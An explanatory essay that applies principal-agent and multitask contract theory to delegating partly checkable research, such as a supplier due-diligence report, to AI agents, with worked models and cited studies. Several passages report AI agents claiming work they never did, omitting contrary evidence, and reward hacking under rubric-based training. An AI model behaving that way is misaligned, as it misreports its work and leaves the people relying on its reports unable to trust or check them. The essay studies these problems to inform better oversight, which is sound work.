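# What contract theory predicts about delegating partly checkable work to AI

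## Which parts of a delegated job can be verified

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to do work on its behalf when it cannot watch all of that work. The principal bears the results. Shareholders and the managers they hire are the textbook example, and economists have built formal models of such relationships since the 1970s. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) names Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper on the theory of the firm as the classic work. A central difficulty in these models is hidden action, which means that the principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did. Because luck also affects the outcome, it does not prove whether the agent took care.

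AI developers now sell programs that take the agent's role. In January 2025, OpenAI released its first, Operator, which carries out tasks in a web browser. Such a program takes a general instruction, plans the steps, uses search engines and other tools, and delivers a finished product. The principal, who ordered the product, can check only some of it. Economists have studied this situation extensively, most famously in the multitask model, where paying for the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the other parts. To apply their work, the principal first has to know which parts of the job can be checked.

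*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that an AI system can have a conflict of interest with people, as a human agent with his own wants can, even though its designers choose its goal. The conflict arises whenever the reward used to train the system differs from what people really want. The system then does well by its reward even where that leaves people worse off, without being lazy or meaning harm.

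### The supplier report

Suppose a manufacturer is about to depend on one outside firm for a critical component. Its purchasing manager asks an AI agent for a report on whether the company should rely on that supplier. The agent searches the web, goes through filings and news stories, and returns ten pages with citations and a recommendation. (Two suppliers are now in play. From here on "the parts maker" is the firm under examination, and "the supplier" is the company that trains or runs the AI system and sells its work.)

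The qualities the manager wants from the report fall into three classes. A quality is *verifiable* if someone can establish it well enough for an enforcer (a court, an acceptance test or a training reward) to act on it. It is *observable but not verifiable* if the manager can see it but cannot prove it to an enforcer or express it as a rule. It is *unobservable* if she does not see it when she accepts the work, and perhaps never will.

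A program can verify whether citations link to live pages by requesting each address and recording the response. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for 53,090 links from ten systems, none newer than 2025. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of the links failed, and 3 to 13 percent had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking their own answers, confirmed failures fell below 1 percent. But the tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the links, largely because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

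It is also possible to verify that a figure matches its source, as long as the source states the figure plainly. Graders disagree more about whether a source supports a whole sentence. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to judge this for commercial research products and found citation accuracy between 40 and 80 percent, but the model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones in a sample of 100. A source can also fully support a sentence and still be unreliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

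Relevance and clarity are observable but not verifiable. The manager can tell after a few pages whether the report deals with what worried her, such as the parts maker's dependence on a single plant, or obscures it with pages of corporate history. If she withholds payment because the history is irrelevant, the supplier can answer that it is relevant, and she has little to show an arbitrator except her opinion.

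The person who delegated the work can't observe at delivery whether the agent looked for evidence against its conclusion and passed on what it found. A report that mentions no lawsuits against the parts maker reads the same whether the agent searched court records and found none, never looked, or found one and left it out. Checking the citations doesn't help much, because they can be accurate even when the evidence is an unrepresentative sample, as *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of AI graders, includes a passage about mice from which the researchers deleted the strongest findings but kept a remark that the first search had turned up little on the question. The edited passage still looks like a careful summary.

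The manager could repeat the research herself, but then she would have little reason to delegate it. In due diligence, according to *DRNOISE* (2026), people act on the agent's conclusion without re-reading every source. The benchmark placed one ordinary-looking document with a conflicting answer in the material agents could search, and the agents did not consistently check the underlying records to resolve the conflict.

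Asking the agent what it did is not much better. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a review of studies of agents that carry out scientific research, includes one in which Kim and colleagues attributed most of 114 integrity failures to work that the agents claimed but never did, or to numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Those agents had a different job from the one in the example, but the lesson probably transfers. A closing line saying that an extensive search found nothing adverse comes from the same agent, so it isn't independent evidence that the search took place.

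### Why nobody writes the complete contract

Economists call the ideal agreement a *complete contingent contract*. It is enforceable and fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, so the agent's incentives match the principal's objective exactly. In practice, it is routinely impossible to write one, for reasons that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect from several decades of work in law and economics.

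Contracts leave out some circumstances because nobody foresees them. For example, the manager asks about the parts maker's finances, and a week later a government bans exports of the company's main raw material. She could foresee other circumstances, but thinking them through and describing them takes more effort than it is worth, since most of them will never arise. A term is also useless if the enforcer cannot tell whether the agent complied, or can tell only with effort out of proportion to the stakes. "The agent shall search diligently for contrary evidence" covers the right thing and is easy to understand, but no court could apply it with only ten finished pages as evidence.

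Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at a fixed price. The contract doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten. When both parties are people, law and custom supply the missing terms. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they would rather settle a point later, when they expect to know more. A manager, for example, may well prefer to read a draft before deciding what else she wants to know.

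The same paper compares these reasons with the reasons why designers give AI systems faulty rewards. Designers cannot think of every situation either, their engineering time costs money, and nobody yet knows how to implement some rewards. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, likewise treat reward specification as an unavoidably incomplete contract, and conclude that one can know an AI agent is an optimiser without knowing what it optimises. The parallel is loose in places, since an unsolved learning problem is not quite the same obstacle as a judge's lack of evidence, but in both cases something that people care about ends up with no enforceable term. One classic answer is ownership, which gives the owner the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

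### The three contracts behind one report

Three agreements shape what the manager receives: the reward used in training, the instructions and acceptance test for the task, and the commercial terms with the supplier. Different parties enforce them, so a quality of the work may be verifiable under one agreement but not another.

The supplier sets the training reward long before the manager uses the system. In reinforcement learning, the system produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithm acts as the enforcer of whatever the score rewards, including mistakes. A quality is verifiable here only if a grader can check it many thousands of times with little effort. Unlike any customer, the supplier can build practice tasks where it already knows the truth. *DRNOISE* planted a misleading document in its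 task, so a grader can check whether the agent dealt with the contrary evidence. Success on such tasks doesn't establish that the agent will do the same in the manager's report, where nobody knows the truth in advance.

The manager writes the instructions and either applies the acceptance test herself or sets up a program to do it. She enforces the instructions by accepting the report, sending it back or throwing it away, so something is verifiable only if her test can establish it on the day of delivery. Her instructions may leave more open than she realizes. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two research agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth potential in 12 of the 36 runs and to long-term resilience in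 another 12, and named no priority in the rest. No agent asked what the priority meant. Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it, so a test of whether the agent had followed the instruction would have passed nearly all of them.

But under the growth instruction the two agents reached opposite conclusions. In the reports that ranked the companies, OpenAI's agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while Anthropic's went by the pace of growth and favoured Alphabet. The study was small and covered only one pair of companies, and the agents differed in tools and settings as well as in model, so it can't support a comparison of the two developers. But the user never chose the criterion that decided the answer. "Rely on", in the manager's request, is at least as ambiguous as "growth". It could mean that the parts maker will stay solvent, or that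 it will deliver on time.

Commercial terms cover matters such as price, availability, refunds and liability. A court or an arbitrator enforces them on evidence that a stranger to the business can follow, which is usually the hardest standard to meet. Nine hours of downtime would meet it, but a shallow analysis would not. A *smart contract*, a program that releases a payment once a condition holds, can take over part of the court's role. But it cannot assess the quality of complex work, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes an AI judge that reads the output and returns a pass or a fail for the program to act on. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, are more cautious about such work. They think a principal can delegate without trust where checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof. Where checking is hard, the principal needs either an agent that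 it has good reason to trust or expensive oversight. Their example of a hard case is open-ended research, which is what the manager has ordered.

The three agreements are only loosely connected. The manager can reject a report, and even get a refund, without changing the reward used to train the agent.

### How to sort a job

A principal can sort a job's qualities by asking, for each one, who could tell whether the agent delivered it, when they could tell, what checking would cost them, and whether the agent could make the work appear to have that quality when it doesn't. Faking deserves more weight with AI agents than with people, because AI agents can produce fluent, confident text with almost no effort. For the supplier report, the answers are roughly as follows (the costs are guesses for a ten-page document).

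| Quality | Who could tell | When | Cost | Could the agent fake the sign? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations resolve | A program | At delivery | Almost none | Hardly, though a live link may be beside the point | Verifiable |
| Figures match their sources | Anyone who opens the source | At delivery | Minutes per figure | Hardly, if someone does open it | Verifiable |
| Relevance and clarity | The manager | On reading | An hour | Partly, with tidy headings and assured prose | Observable but not verifiable |
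| Contrary evidence sought | Someone with the full search record | After an audit | Hours | Yes, by claiming a thorough search | Unobservable at delivery |
| Contrary evidence reported | Someone who has read what the agent read | After an audit | Hours or days | Yes, with a section on minor risks | Unobservable at delivery |
| Sound recommendation | The manager, in part | Years later | Little, but luck blurs the answer | For a while | Unobservable at delivery |

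The classes are not fixed, since a record of the agent's searches moves "contrary evidence sought" some way up the table. Sharma and Suchdev kept all 450 queries from their runs, and two people independently labelled a sample of 90 by whether the query asked about resilience, including business risks and exposure to downturns. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.84. So outsiders who have the log can largely agree on whether an agent looked for bad news. The logs also showed that the Anthropic agent never opened a page and wrote its reports from search results alone, which would have been hard to notice from the finished reports. A supplier that starts to reward risk-related queries should expect agents to issue such queries and ignore the results.

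Repeating a job can also reveal what a single report would not show. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes using AI agents to rerun published empirical studies under many defensible choices of method. For one study, only the published way of constructing the sample, out of several variants, gave a statistically significant result at the usual threshold. *When AI Analysts Disagree* stresses that this pattern does not establish selective reporting, but readers of the published study could not have seen it. The manager could order her report ten times and see how often the recommendation changes. Whether that is worth the money depends on the costs of auditing.

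She can also redesign the job so that more of it falls in the top rows. *DelegateEval* (2026) summarises a rule from Tomašev and colleagues, contract-first decomposition, which is to keep breaking a task into smaller ones until a test or a proof can establish that each is complete. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly calls for finished text that ties every key claim to specific evidence, leaves contradictions visible and takes little effort to check. Both approaches help her check what the report contains, but they do little to reveal a lawsuit it omits. Someone must also still judge whether the pieces together justify relying on the parts maker.

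### Rubrics and AI graders

Since 2025 developers have found a way to put much of this judgement into a score. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a particular task, each with a weight, and an AI grader marks every criterion as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the result as a training reward:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

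Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader finds it met and 0 if not. Checking an answer against a known correct one is the special case with a single criterion. In one version the team gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a rubric for the supplier report has one criterion of each kind, in that order: the report gives the parts maker's debts with a source, compares it with named competitors, describes its plants, and avoids unsupported claims. A report that meets all but the last scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. If the grader overlooks the unsupported claim, the report scores 1.

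Rubrics do carry information. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the best variant of rubric-based training beat training on a grader's overall mark from 1 to 10 by up to a relative 31 percent. HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so the 7 percent gain on a multiple-choice science test is perhaps the cleaner result. Rubrics expand what an enforcer can act on when setting the training reward, because they put a number on completeness and even clarity. But the number is still a grader's opinion. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, calls rubric rewards interpretable but not deterministically verifiable, unlike rewards from programmatic checks. A score counts as verification only if a second grader would give the same one, it tracks the fact it stands for, and it still does so after the agent has trained on it.

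The best evidence on agreement between graders comes from work very close to the supplier report. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived a large set of yes-or-no checks from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, had ten agents write reports of the same types, and gave the resulting 989 reports to two AI graders. The graders agreed with a κ of 0.71 on whether a piece of analysis was present, such as a comparison with named competitors on like-for-like figures. Their median κ was only 0.16 on ten general rules about whether the arguments were valid. On the rule about source qualifications, one grader flagged 341 cases and the other 25, with 8 in common. The lower agreement on validity may be partly because those rules were vaguer and the two graders ran at different effort settings. Still, if a supplier's payment depended on valid arguments, it could vary greatly with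 the manager's choice of grader.

Graders who agree with each other can also both be wrong. The first author, a finance graduate student, marked 300 of the presence checks without seeing the two graders' answers and agreed with them 74 and 72 percent of the time. The sample was weighted towards checks on which the graders had disagreed. The presence score also deliberately excludes accuracy, so a report can get full marks for a competitor comparison in which every number is wrong.

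A score is more likely to mislead when it is used to train a model than when it is only used to grade one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and science rubrics and compared the training grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With a weak grader on the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. A strong grader helped, keeping that share between 15 and 21 percent.

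The strong grader did not fix the rubric. In the medical run with that grader, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. Their evidence is a correlation rather than a controlled test, with one training run per setting and only AI models as judges, but the explanation is plausible. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than to list every way an answer can mislead. A rubric for the supplier report can require a section on risks, but the agent can fill it with exchange rates and bad weather and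 leave out the lawsuit. Only someone who already knew about the lawsuit could write a rubric item about it.

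## How strongly to reward the part that can be measured

The manager knows which parts of the supplier report she can verify, and now has to decide how much of the reward should depend on them. Rewarding well-sourced figures can draw effort away from the search for contrary evidence. When it does, a flat fee may serve her better than an incentive based on what she can measure.

The standard account of when that happens is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain why employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage, when models in which a worker has only one task predict performance pay almost everywhere. They also had in mind a dispute of the time over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by scores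 to drill the basic skills on the test at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the opponents can be right even if the tests are perfectly accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

The theory is about people who work for pay, so suppose for now that the manager commissions her report from a human analyst.

### The linear model

The analyst chooses how much effort to put into each of $n$ tasks, written $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$. His effort costs him $C(t)$, a sum of money that stands for tiredness, boredom and whatever else he could have done with the time. The function is strictly convex, which roughly means that each further unit of effort costs him more than the last. The same effort brings the manager a benefit $B(t)$, which she may never be able to measure. What she can measure is a set of signals:

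$$x=\mu(t)+\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu(t)$ is the average score for a given effort, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, normally distributed around zero. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the noise in the signals. If she cannot measure a task at all, its signal has infinite variance.

She pays a wage that rises in a straight line with the signals:

$$w=\alpha^{T}x+\beta$$

The fixed part is $\beta$. Each entry of $\alpha$ is the incentive strength on one signal, meaning the extra pay for one more unit of it. The analyst dislikes risk to a degree $r$, with $r=0$ for someone who cares only about his average pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom give him an exponential utility function, and with normal noise this makes his uncertain position worth a simple sure sum, his certainty equivalent:

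$$CE=\alpha^{T}\mu(t)+\beta-C(t)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\alpha^{T}\Sigma\alpha$$

This is his expected wage, less the cost of his effort, less a risk premium. The premium grows with $\alpha^{T}\Sigma\alpha$, the variance of his pay. The manager is neutral towards risk and expects $B(t)-\alpha^{T}\mu(t)-\beta$. When one adds the two positions together, the wage cancels:

$$S=B(t)-C(t)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\alpha^{T}\Sigma\alpha$$

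The fixed part of the wage, $\beta$, does not appear in the total surplus $S$ because it only moves money from one party to the other. Both parties can therefore gain from the $\alpha$ that makes $S$ largest, using $\beta$ to share the gain. This is why the theory is used to find the contract with the largest total surplus, even though the manager designs it.

She can't set $t$ directly. The analyst chooses it, and he looks only at his own certainty equivalent. If one counts effort in units of expected score, so that $\mu(t)=t$, and if he does at least a little of every task, his choice satisfies

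$$\alpha_i=C_i(t)\quad\text{for every task } i$$

where $C_i$ is the marginal cost of task $i$. He keeps working at a task until one more unit would cost him as much as it pays.

Write $C_{ij}$ for the amount by which another unit of task $j$ raises the marginal cost of task $i$. Differentiating the analyst's condition shows that his efforts respond to pay according to the inverse of the matrix $[C_{ij}]$. With that response substituted into $S$, and the derivative of $S$ set to zero, the best incentive strengths are

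$$\alpha=\left(I+r\,[C_{ij}]\,\Sigma\right)^{-1}B'$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $B'$ lists the marginal benefits $B_1,\dots,B_n$.

The formula is simplest when $C_{ij}=0$ for different tasks and the noise terms are independent. It reduces to $\alpha_i=B_i/(1+rC_{ii}\sigma_i^2)$, so the manager pays the marginal value of each task, less a discount for risk. The discount is larger if the signal is noisy, the analyst is cautious, or his effort hardly responds to pay (a high $C_{ii}$). In this case she can set the rate for sourcing without considering the report's other tasks, but she can't do so when the tasks affect each other's cost.

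The straight-line wage needs a defence, because a bonus for passing a threshold can do better in a one-shot version of the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that a linear wage is optimal if the agent works continuously and watches his results accumulate. Gibbons (2001) explains the intuition in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. A worker with a quota has no reason to exert himself once he has met it, whereas a constant rate gives him the same incentive every day. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model best fits piece rates and commissions over a month or a year. An acceptance test that a report either passes or fails is a threshold, so the formulas describe it only loosely.

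### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Let task 1 be sourcing: finding figures and tying them to documents that someone can check. Let task 2 be the search for evidence against the recommendation. The manager has a signal for the first, $x=t_1+\varepsilon$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and nothing for the second. The analyst's two conditions become

$$C_1(t_1,t_2)=\alpha_1,\qquad C_2(t_1,t_2)=0$$

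He carries the search for contrary evidence only to the point where it stops being its own reward. If the manager raises $\alpha_1$ a little, the second condition must still hold, so $C_{12}\,dt_1+C_{22}\,dt_2=0$, and therefore

$$dt_2=-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}\,dt_1$$

The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ works like an exchange rate. It is the amount of task 2 that disappears for each additional unit of task 1. Substituting into the first condition gives the response of task 1 itself:

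$$\frac{dt_1}{d\alpha_1}=\frac{1}{C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}}$$

A small rise in $\alpha_1$ changes the surplus by $(B_1-\alpha_1)\,dt_1+B_2\,dt_2-r\sigma^2\alpha_1\,d\alpha_1$. Setting this to zero and solving gives

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The numerator is the value of one more unit of sourcing minus the value of the contrary evidence it displaces. The denominator is the discount for risk, as before. When the two tasks compete for the analyst's effort ($C_{12}>0$), the reward for sourcing should be lower than the value of sourcing alone would suggest, and the more the manager cares about contrary evidence, the lower it should be. She can't pay for contrary evidence, so she can encourage it through pay only by paying less for sourcing.

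If $B_1$ is smaller than $B_2C_{12}/C_{22}$, the best $\alpha_1$ is negative, which would mean fining the analyst for each well-sourced figure. He could avoid the fine by leaving the sources out. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when an agent can lower his own score without effort, the principal's best choice in such cases is to offer no incentive, even if she values the task and has a perfectly reliable measure of it.

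### A worked example

A cost function with convenient numbers shows how large these effects can be:

$$C=\tfrac12(t_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(t_2-1)^2+\tfrac12(t_1-1)(t_2-1)$$

The analyst's cost function has $C_{11}=C_{22}=1$ and $C_{12}=0.5$, and is lowest at one unit of each task. He therefore does one unit each of sourcing and looking for contrary evidence for his fixed fee alone, because he takes some pride in his work or would be bored otherwise. This example leaves out risk, and each unit of sourcing is worth $B_1=1$ to the manager. With reward $\alpha$ on sourcing, the two conditions give $t_1=1+\tfrac43\alpha$ and $t_2=1-\tfrac23\alpha$, and his effort costs him $\tfrac23\alpha^2$.

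| Value of a unit of task 2 | α on task 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Benefit to the manager | Cost to the analyst | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

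When contrary evidence is worth as much as sourcing, the formula gives a best reward of $1-1\times0.5=0.5$. A reward of 1, which would be best if sourcing were the whole job, does no better than a fixed fee.

When contrary evidence is worth twice as much as sourcing, the best reward for sourcing is zero. At $\alpha=1$ the analyst does 1.33 more units of sourcing and 0.67 fewer units of searching for contrary evidence. Each lost unit of search was worth 2, so the manager's benefit stays at 3. The analyst's extra effort is wasted, so total surplus is 0.67 lower than under fixed pay. In the manager's records, however, the number of well-sourced figures would more than double.

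The table also leaves out how much she loses because she can't measure task 2. If she could pay for both tasks, she would set the rates at 1 and 2. The analyst would then do one unit of sourcing and three of looking for contrary evidence, for a surplus of 5. This ideal plan needs no additional sourcing, so adjusting $\alpha$, the reward on sourcing, cannot recover any of the missing 2.

Noise would lower the best reward further in the first case. With $r\sigma^2=1$, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. In the second case, the best reward stays at zero because the numerator is zero.

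### When rewarding one task helps the other

The formula also allows for tasks that help each other. To check the parts maker's debts against a source, the analyst has to open its annual report, which also contains the note on pending lawsuits, so doing the first task makes the second easier. In the model, $C_{12}$ is then negative, and the term for displaced value adds to the numerator instead of reducing it.

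If $C_{12}$ in the example is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the best reward for sourcing rises to 1.5 when contrary evidence is worth 1, and to 2 when it is worth 2. Both rates exceed what sourcing itself is worth to the manager, but she pays them because rewarding sourcing also leads the analyst to search more for contrary evidence. With the reward at 2, the analyst does 3.67 units of sourcing and 2.33 of the search, and total surplus is 5.67, compared with 3 under a fixed fee.

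The sign of $C_{12}$ can change the best policy from paying nothing to paying double. That sign depends on how work on one task changes the analyst's cost of working on the other. It does not depend on whether the manager finds the two tasks more useful together, because the cross-effects in $B$ do not enter the formula. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers, everyone may agree that students need both arithmetic and reasoning, but the best pay depends on whether an hour spent on arithmetic makes it easier or harder for the teacher to get to reasoning. For the report, I guess that the first hours in the filings help with both tasks and that later hours compete, so a modest reward does good and a large one does harm.

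Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, also allow for both cases, and they find another problem, which is that the agent can concentrate too much on some tasks. They describe the optimal schemes in their model as generally "fragile" to small changes, which is a reason not to trust a precisely calculated rate.

### When fixed pay is best

In the example a fixed fee won only because contrary evidence was valuable enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 describes a situation in which it wins whatever the exact values. Their case is a contractor who renovates a house. Owners suffer badly from delays and could easily write a bonus for finishing on time into the contract, yet such clauses are surprisingly rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, while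 a homeowner cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. (They concede another explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void a deadline.)

The proposition requires a stronger assumption about cost. The agent has a single stock of attention that he can divide between the tasks as he likes, so his cost depends only on the total, $T=t_1+t_2$. He enjoys working up to some total $\bar T>0$, where his cost is lowest, and must be paid to do more. The proposition also assumes that the unmeasured task is essential, so $B(t_1,0)=0$ however much of the measured task he does. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the agent is risk-neutral.

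The proof compares three possible rewards for the measured task:

- If $\alpha=0$, the analyst works for the total $\bar T$ and does not mind how he divides it. The manager can ask for the division she likes best. Some of it goes to task 2, so the benefit is positive, and the surplus is the largest possible value of $B(t_1,\bar T-t_1)$ less $C(\bar T)$.
- If $\alpha>0$, every minute that he moves from task 2 to task 1 earns him money and costs him nothing, so he moves them all. The benefit falls to zero. What remains is $-C(T)$ less any risk premium, and since $\bar T$ is the total with the lowest cost, this can't exceed $-C(\bar T)$. Fixed pay does better.
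- If $\alpha<0$, he avoids task 1 altogether and spends $\bar T$ on task 2. The manager could have asked for that division under fixed pay, without the risk premium, so she gains nothing.

The result depends heavily on effort being perfectly substitutable between the tasks. When it is, any positive reward for the measured task, even a cent, ends all effort on the unmeasured one. In the worked example, the analyst searched less for contrary evidence as the reward rose, but stopped only at $\alpha=1.5$. That stopping point falls as $C_{12}$ rises towards 1, the value at which the tasks become perfect substitutes. It is about 0.21 when $C_{12}$ is 0.9, and 0.02 when $C_{12}$ is 0.99. Few real jobs consist of perfectly substitutable tasks. An analyst who has spent all day matching figures may welcome a change, and that alone makes the tasks imperfect substitutes.

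The analyst must also do some work without a reward for it. Models with a single task usually assume that he does none, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this is harmless there because it doesn't affect the best contract. With several tasks, the assumption matters a great deal. If $\bar T$ were zero, fixed pay would produce nothing and a reward for sourcing would produce only sourcing, which is worthless by itself, so the manager would have no reason to commission the report. The proof also requires a mild form of good faith, which is that the analyst divides his time as she asks when he has no stake in the division.

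The conclusion also fails if the unmeasured task is useful but not essential. If a report that includes no contrary evidence is still worth something, the manager has to compare a balanced report from an unhurried analyst with a one-sided but heavily sourced report from an analyst who works hard for his bonus. She might reasonably choose the second when little is at stake, as in a report on a paper clip supplier.

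Intermediate rewards can also be a poor compromise. If even the first unit of a task is unpleasant, so that its marginal cost at zero effort is some $c>0$, a reward below $c$ gets no effort. A reward high enough to get effort carries a risk premium of at least $\tfrac12 r c^2\sigma^2$, however little work results. Rewarding a task therefore has a fixed cost, and the manager may do best to reward it strongly or not at all.

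Prendergast (1999), in a survey of the field, predicted that explicit performance contracts will typically not be used for complex jobs, where workers have many opportunities to shift effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same model to study who should own the equipment, how to divide tasks between people and what workers may do on the side, since each of these also changes which activities compete with the measured task for workers' effort.

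### Why the argument does not depend on risk

Older models of incentives explain weak rewards by the agent's aversion to risk. With one task and a contractible output, the best rate is $1/(1+r\sigma^2C'')$ when a unit of output is worth 1. If the agent doesn't mind risk ($r=0$), the rate is 1, and the principal can sell the whole job to the agent for a fee and let him keep what it produces. If risk aversion were the only reason for weak rewards, the theory would be much less interesting for large companies, which can bear risk easily.

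But the worked example had no risk term, and the best reward in it was still 0.5 or 0. Proposition 1 also holds for a risk-neutral agent. This is because selling the job to the analyst would require him to receive its full value, $B$, which is the manager's benefit from the report. He can't collect $B$, and no court can calculate it, because it depends on decisions she makes for years afterwards. She can sell him only the signal, which pays for sourcing alone.

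The formula for $\alpha$ keeps the same form without risk if the analyst can manipulate the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that the waste from manipulation can take the place of noise. Suppose the analyst can add $m$ units to his score by splitting one sourced figure into several, which takes $m^2/2k$ of effort, so a larger $k$ means that padding is easier. He pads until $m=k\alpha$ and wastes $\tfrac12k\alpha^2$ of effort. This is the risk premium with $k$ in place of $r\sigma^2$, so every result above carries over, including the fall from 0.5 to 0.29 when $k=1$. The reward should therefore be weaker when the measure is easier to inflate, just as it should be when the measure is noisier.

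### What makes a measure worth rewarding

Sourcing had a clean signal in the example, but many measures respond to both good and bad work. A count of citations rises when the analyst does real research, and also when he cites three documents for a fact that needs one. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that reward something other than the principal's objective and found that they do not, in general, give the best possible incentives, even to a risk-neutral agent. In his model, the agent acts knowing more about the circumstances than the principal, so he can put his effort where it raises the measure most. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, reduced the quality of a measure to two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk.

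Gibbons gives a simple version with two actions. The true value of the work is $y$ and the measure is $p$:

$$y=f_1t_1+f_2t_2+\varepsilon,\qquad p=g_1t_1+g_2t_2+\varphi$$

The $f$'s are what a unit of each action adds to value, the $g$'s are what it adds to the measure, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varphi$ are noise. The agent is risk-neutral, his cost is $\tfrac12t_1^2+\tfrac12t_2^2$, and he does nothing without a reward. A rate of $\alpha$ on the measure leads him to choose $t_1=\alpha g_1$ and $t_2=\alpha g_2$. The surplus is then $\alpha(f_1g_1+f_2g_2)-\tfrac12\alpha^2(g_1^2+g_2^2)$, which is largest at

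$$\alpha^*=\frac{f_1g_1+f_2g_2}{g_1^2+g_2^2}=\frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows $(f_1,f_2)$ and $(g_1,g_2)$. The ratio of their lengths only corrects for units, such as scoring out of 100 instead of 10. The cosine accounts for distortion. It is 1 if the measure rewards the actions in the same proportions as the principal values them, and 0 if the arrows are at right angles, for example when the measure rewards only actions the principal doesn't value.

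Suppose each unit of real research adds 1 to the report's value and 1 to the citation count, while each unit of padding adds 3 to the count and nothing to the value. The best reward rate is then $1/10$. At a rate of 1, the analyst would do one unit of research and three of padding, at a cost of 5, for a report worth 1. Even the best rate secures only 10 percent of the surplus that would be possible if the principal could choose the agent's effort herself. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that for a given measure this share is $\cos^2\theta$. If the agent is risk-averse, the share is multiplied by a further factor that shrinks as noise increases.

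How closely a measure has tracked results in the past is a common but misleading guide to whether to reward it. Gibbons credits a 2000 paper by Baker with showing why. Suppose only action 1 has value, the measure responds only to action 2, and the same random shock affects both value and the measure, so that $\varepsilon=\varphi$. Under any given contract the agent's effort is constant, so value and the measure are perfectly correlated. The measure is still useless, because paying for it produces only action 2. By contrast, a measure that responds only to action 1 is ideal for a risk-neutral agent, even if it carries so much independent noise that its correlation with value is close to zero.

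Something like this could easily happen with supplier reports. Large listed companies leave long paper trails, which give the analyst more to cite and also make a sound recommendation easier. The manager could notice that old reports with more citations were right more often, and start paying per citation. She would get more citations, but the companies' paper trails would not get any longer. She needs to know how the count changes when the analyst works differently on the same company, which she can't learn from old reports.

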